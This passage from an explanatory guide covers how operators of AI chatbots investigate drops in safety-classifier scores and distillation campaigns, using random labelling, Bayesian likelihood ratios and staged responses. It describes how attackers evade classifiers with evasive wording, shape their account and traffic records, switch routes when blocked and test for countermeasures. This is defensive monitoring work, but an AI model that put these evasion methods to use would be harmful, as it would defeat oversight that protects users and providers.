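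OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a similar operation that began in early July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models, rather than breaking into a database, to obtain reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden.

Attackers can shape many of these records. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation that companies also spread their requests over several providers and use intermediaries that automatically disguise user data. Attackers have less control over records held by another company, but they can shape all of these sources to some extent.

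Coordination can also be innocent. If thirty pupils paste the same homework question into a chatbot at the same time, from accounts their school pays for, they produce synchronised, repetitive traffic with a shared payment method. The operator can check this case by phoning the school. To use such signs as evidence, operators need to know how often honest customers show them, and Anthropic gives no figure in its February account.

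### Random samples and human labels

People can find harmful messages that the classifier missed, but the operators should randomly select which messages to label, because an attacker can't arrange to be left out of a random sample. If they label only the messages that a detector ranks as unusual, an attacker can escape review by making harmful messages look ordinary.

In the chatbot example, the share of messages scoring above 0.5 fell from 4% to 2%. If evasive wording caused the whole fall, about 2% of the low-scoring messages are now harmful, and a random sample of 150 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful message. If the schools caused it, the sample should include almost none. People would have to read and label about 30,000 messages to have the same chance of finding a rarer attack that makes up one message in 10,000.

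Random labels alone could separate the three possible causes of the fall, but reading the messages takes time. Other evidence can narrow down the cause sooner or confirm it:

| Evidence | Schools have joined | Software cuts messages off | Users share an evasive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on low-scoring messages | Almost none harmful | Some harmful, with the harmful part after character 200 | Some harmful, including short ones |
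| The operators' test messages | Scores as before | Long ones score lower | Scores as before |
| Second classifier, given the full text | Mostly agrees | Disagrees on long messages | Disagrees on the evasive ones, if the wording doesn't fool it too |
| Account records | Many new accounts from schools | No change | Perhaps new or linked accounts |

### Weighing the evidence

A finding's likelihood ratio is its probability if there is an attack, divided by its probability if there is not. Bayes' rule combines the ratio with what the operators believed beforehand:

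odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 2% of shift alarms come from attacks. A certain residual pattern appears in 90% of attacks and 10% of other alarms, so its ratio is 9. A certain finding in the access logs, such as a login from a stolen account, appears in 40% of attacks and 0.5% of other alarms, a ratio of 80. These figures are invented, but they show how the evidence adds up over 1,000 alarms:

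| What the operators have found | Attacks that fit | Other alarms that fit | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the alarm | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Residual pattern | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Residual pattern and log finding | 7.2 | 0.49 | 94% |
| Log finding, if the attacker can shape the residual | 8 | 4.9 | 62% |

The residual pattern is nine times as common in attacks as in other alarms, but attacks are so rare that five out of six alarms showing it have another cause. The last row assumes an attacker who makes the pattern equally common in attacks and other alarms. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so it provides no evidence either way. Operators who kept using 9 would put the probability of an attack at 94% when it should be 62%.

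Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent once the cause is known. Suppose a failing server sometimes produces both the residual pattern and a false login record, so that 5% of the innocent alarms with the pattern also show the log finding. The ratio for the log finding is then 8 instead of 80, and the two findings together give a probability of only 60%. Two tests run on the same readings are often dependent in this way, which is another reason to look for evidence from a different source.

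Finding nothing is also evidence, but it is usually weaker. If the operators see the residual pattern and find nothing in the logs, the probability of an attack falls from 16% to 10%, since 60% of attacks leave no such entry. It should fall by less if the attacker could have erased the entry.

The assumed share of alarms that are attacks matters as much as the ratios. If that share were only 0.2%, the two independent findings would put the probability of an attack at 59% instead of 94%. Operators can estimate the share from alarms they have fully investigated, but their estimate will tend to be too low if they mistook some past attacks for natural shifts. Ratios from published tests also need care. GPT-4o mini's results give a ratio of about 120 for a single message, but that compares one kind of attack with one set of harmless prompts, and the attackers had not prepared for it.

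### Acting before the cause is known

The probability that justifies an action depends on what mistakes would cost. If missing an attack would be ten times as costly as a needless precaution, the precaution is worth taking once the probability exceeds 1 in 11, or 9%. If banning honest users would be three times as costly as leaving attackers active for another day, a ban should wait until the probability exceeds 75%. In the example, the residual pattern alone would justify the precaution, while the ban would need both findings. This suggests an order of response:

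1. *Limit the harm.* The operators start with steps that are cheap, easy to reverse and reasonable whatever the cause. They could send low-scoring messages on dangerous subjects to a second classifier, or slow down new accounts.
2. *Hold back retraining.* They freeze the model and the monitor's reference data, and store the new messages separately. If the schools turn out to be the cause, the price is a few more days of poorer service for pupils.
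3. *Gather independent evidence.* They begin with what is quick. Test messages and fingerprints can reveal a software fault within minutes, while labels, account records and phone calls take longer.
4. *Adapt or block.* They retrain on messages that people have checked, repair the software, or block the accounts and wordings that the evidence points to.

Leong proposes similar rules for a safety classifier, though they are untested. If the shift monitor raises an alarm and both classifiers give high scores, operators should investigate the shift and label a sample. If the first classifier gives a low score and the second gives at least 0.99, operators should escalate the message as suspected evasion, even without a shift alarm. A score between 0.5 and 0.99 from the second classifier calls for human review.

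Blocking comes last partly because it gives attackers information. Anthropic found that when it banned an account in a reseller's network, a new one took its place. NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers automatically switch routes when a provider blocks them. Distillers also test answer quality to detect countermeasures. An early ban can therefore destroy the pattern operators were still investigating.

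Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers obtain by about 90% to 99%. But blocking also affects honest users. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the classifiers involved wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but customers may still have to pay for legitimate requests that are blocked.

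The cause the operators find may explain only part of the shift, as with the missing songs in the streaming example. If the schools have added a third to the chatbot's traffic, dilution alone would lower the share of high-scoring messages from 4% to 3%. The operators can adapt the classifier to pupils, but the share fell to 2%, so they still have to find out what caused the rest of the drop.
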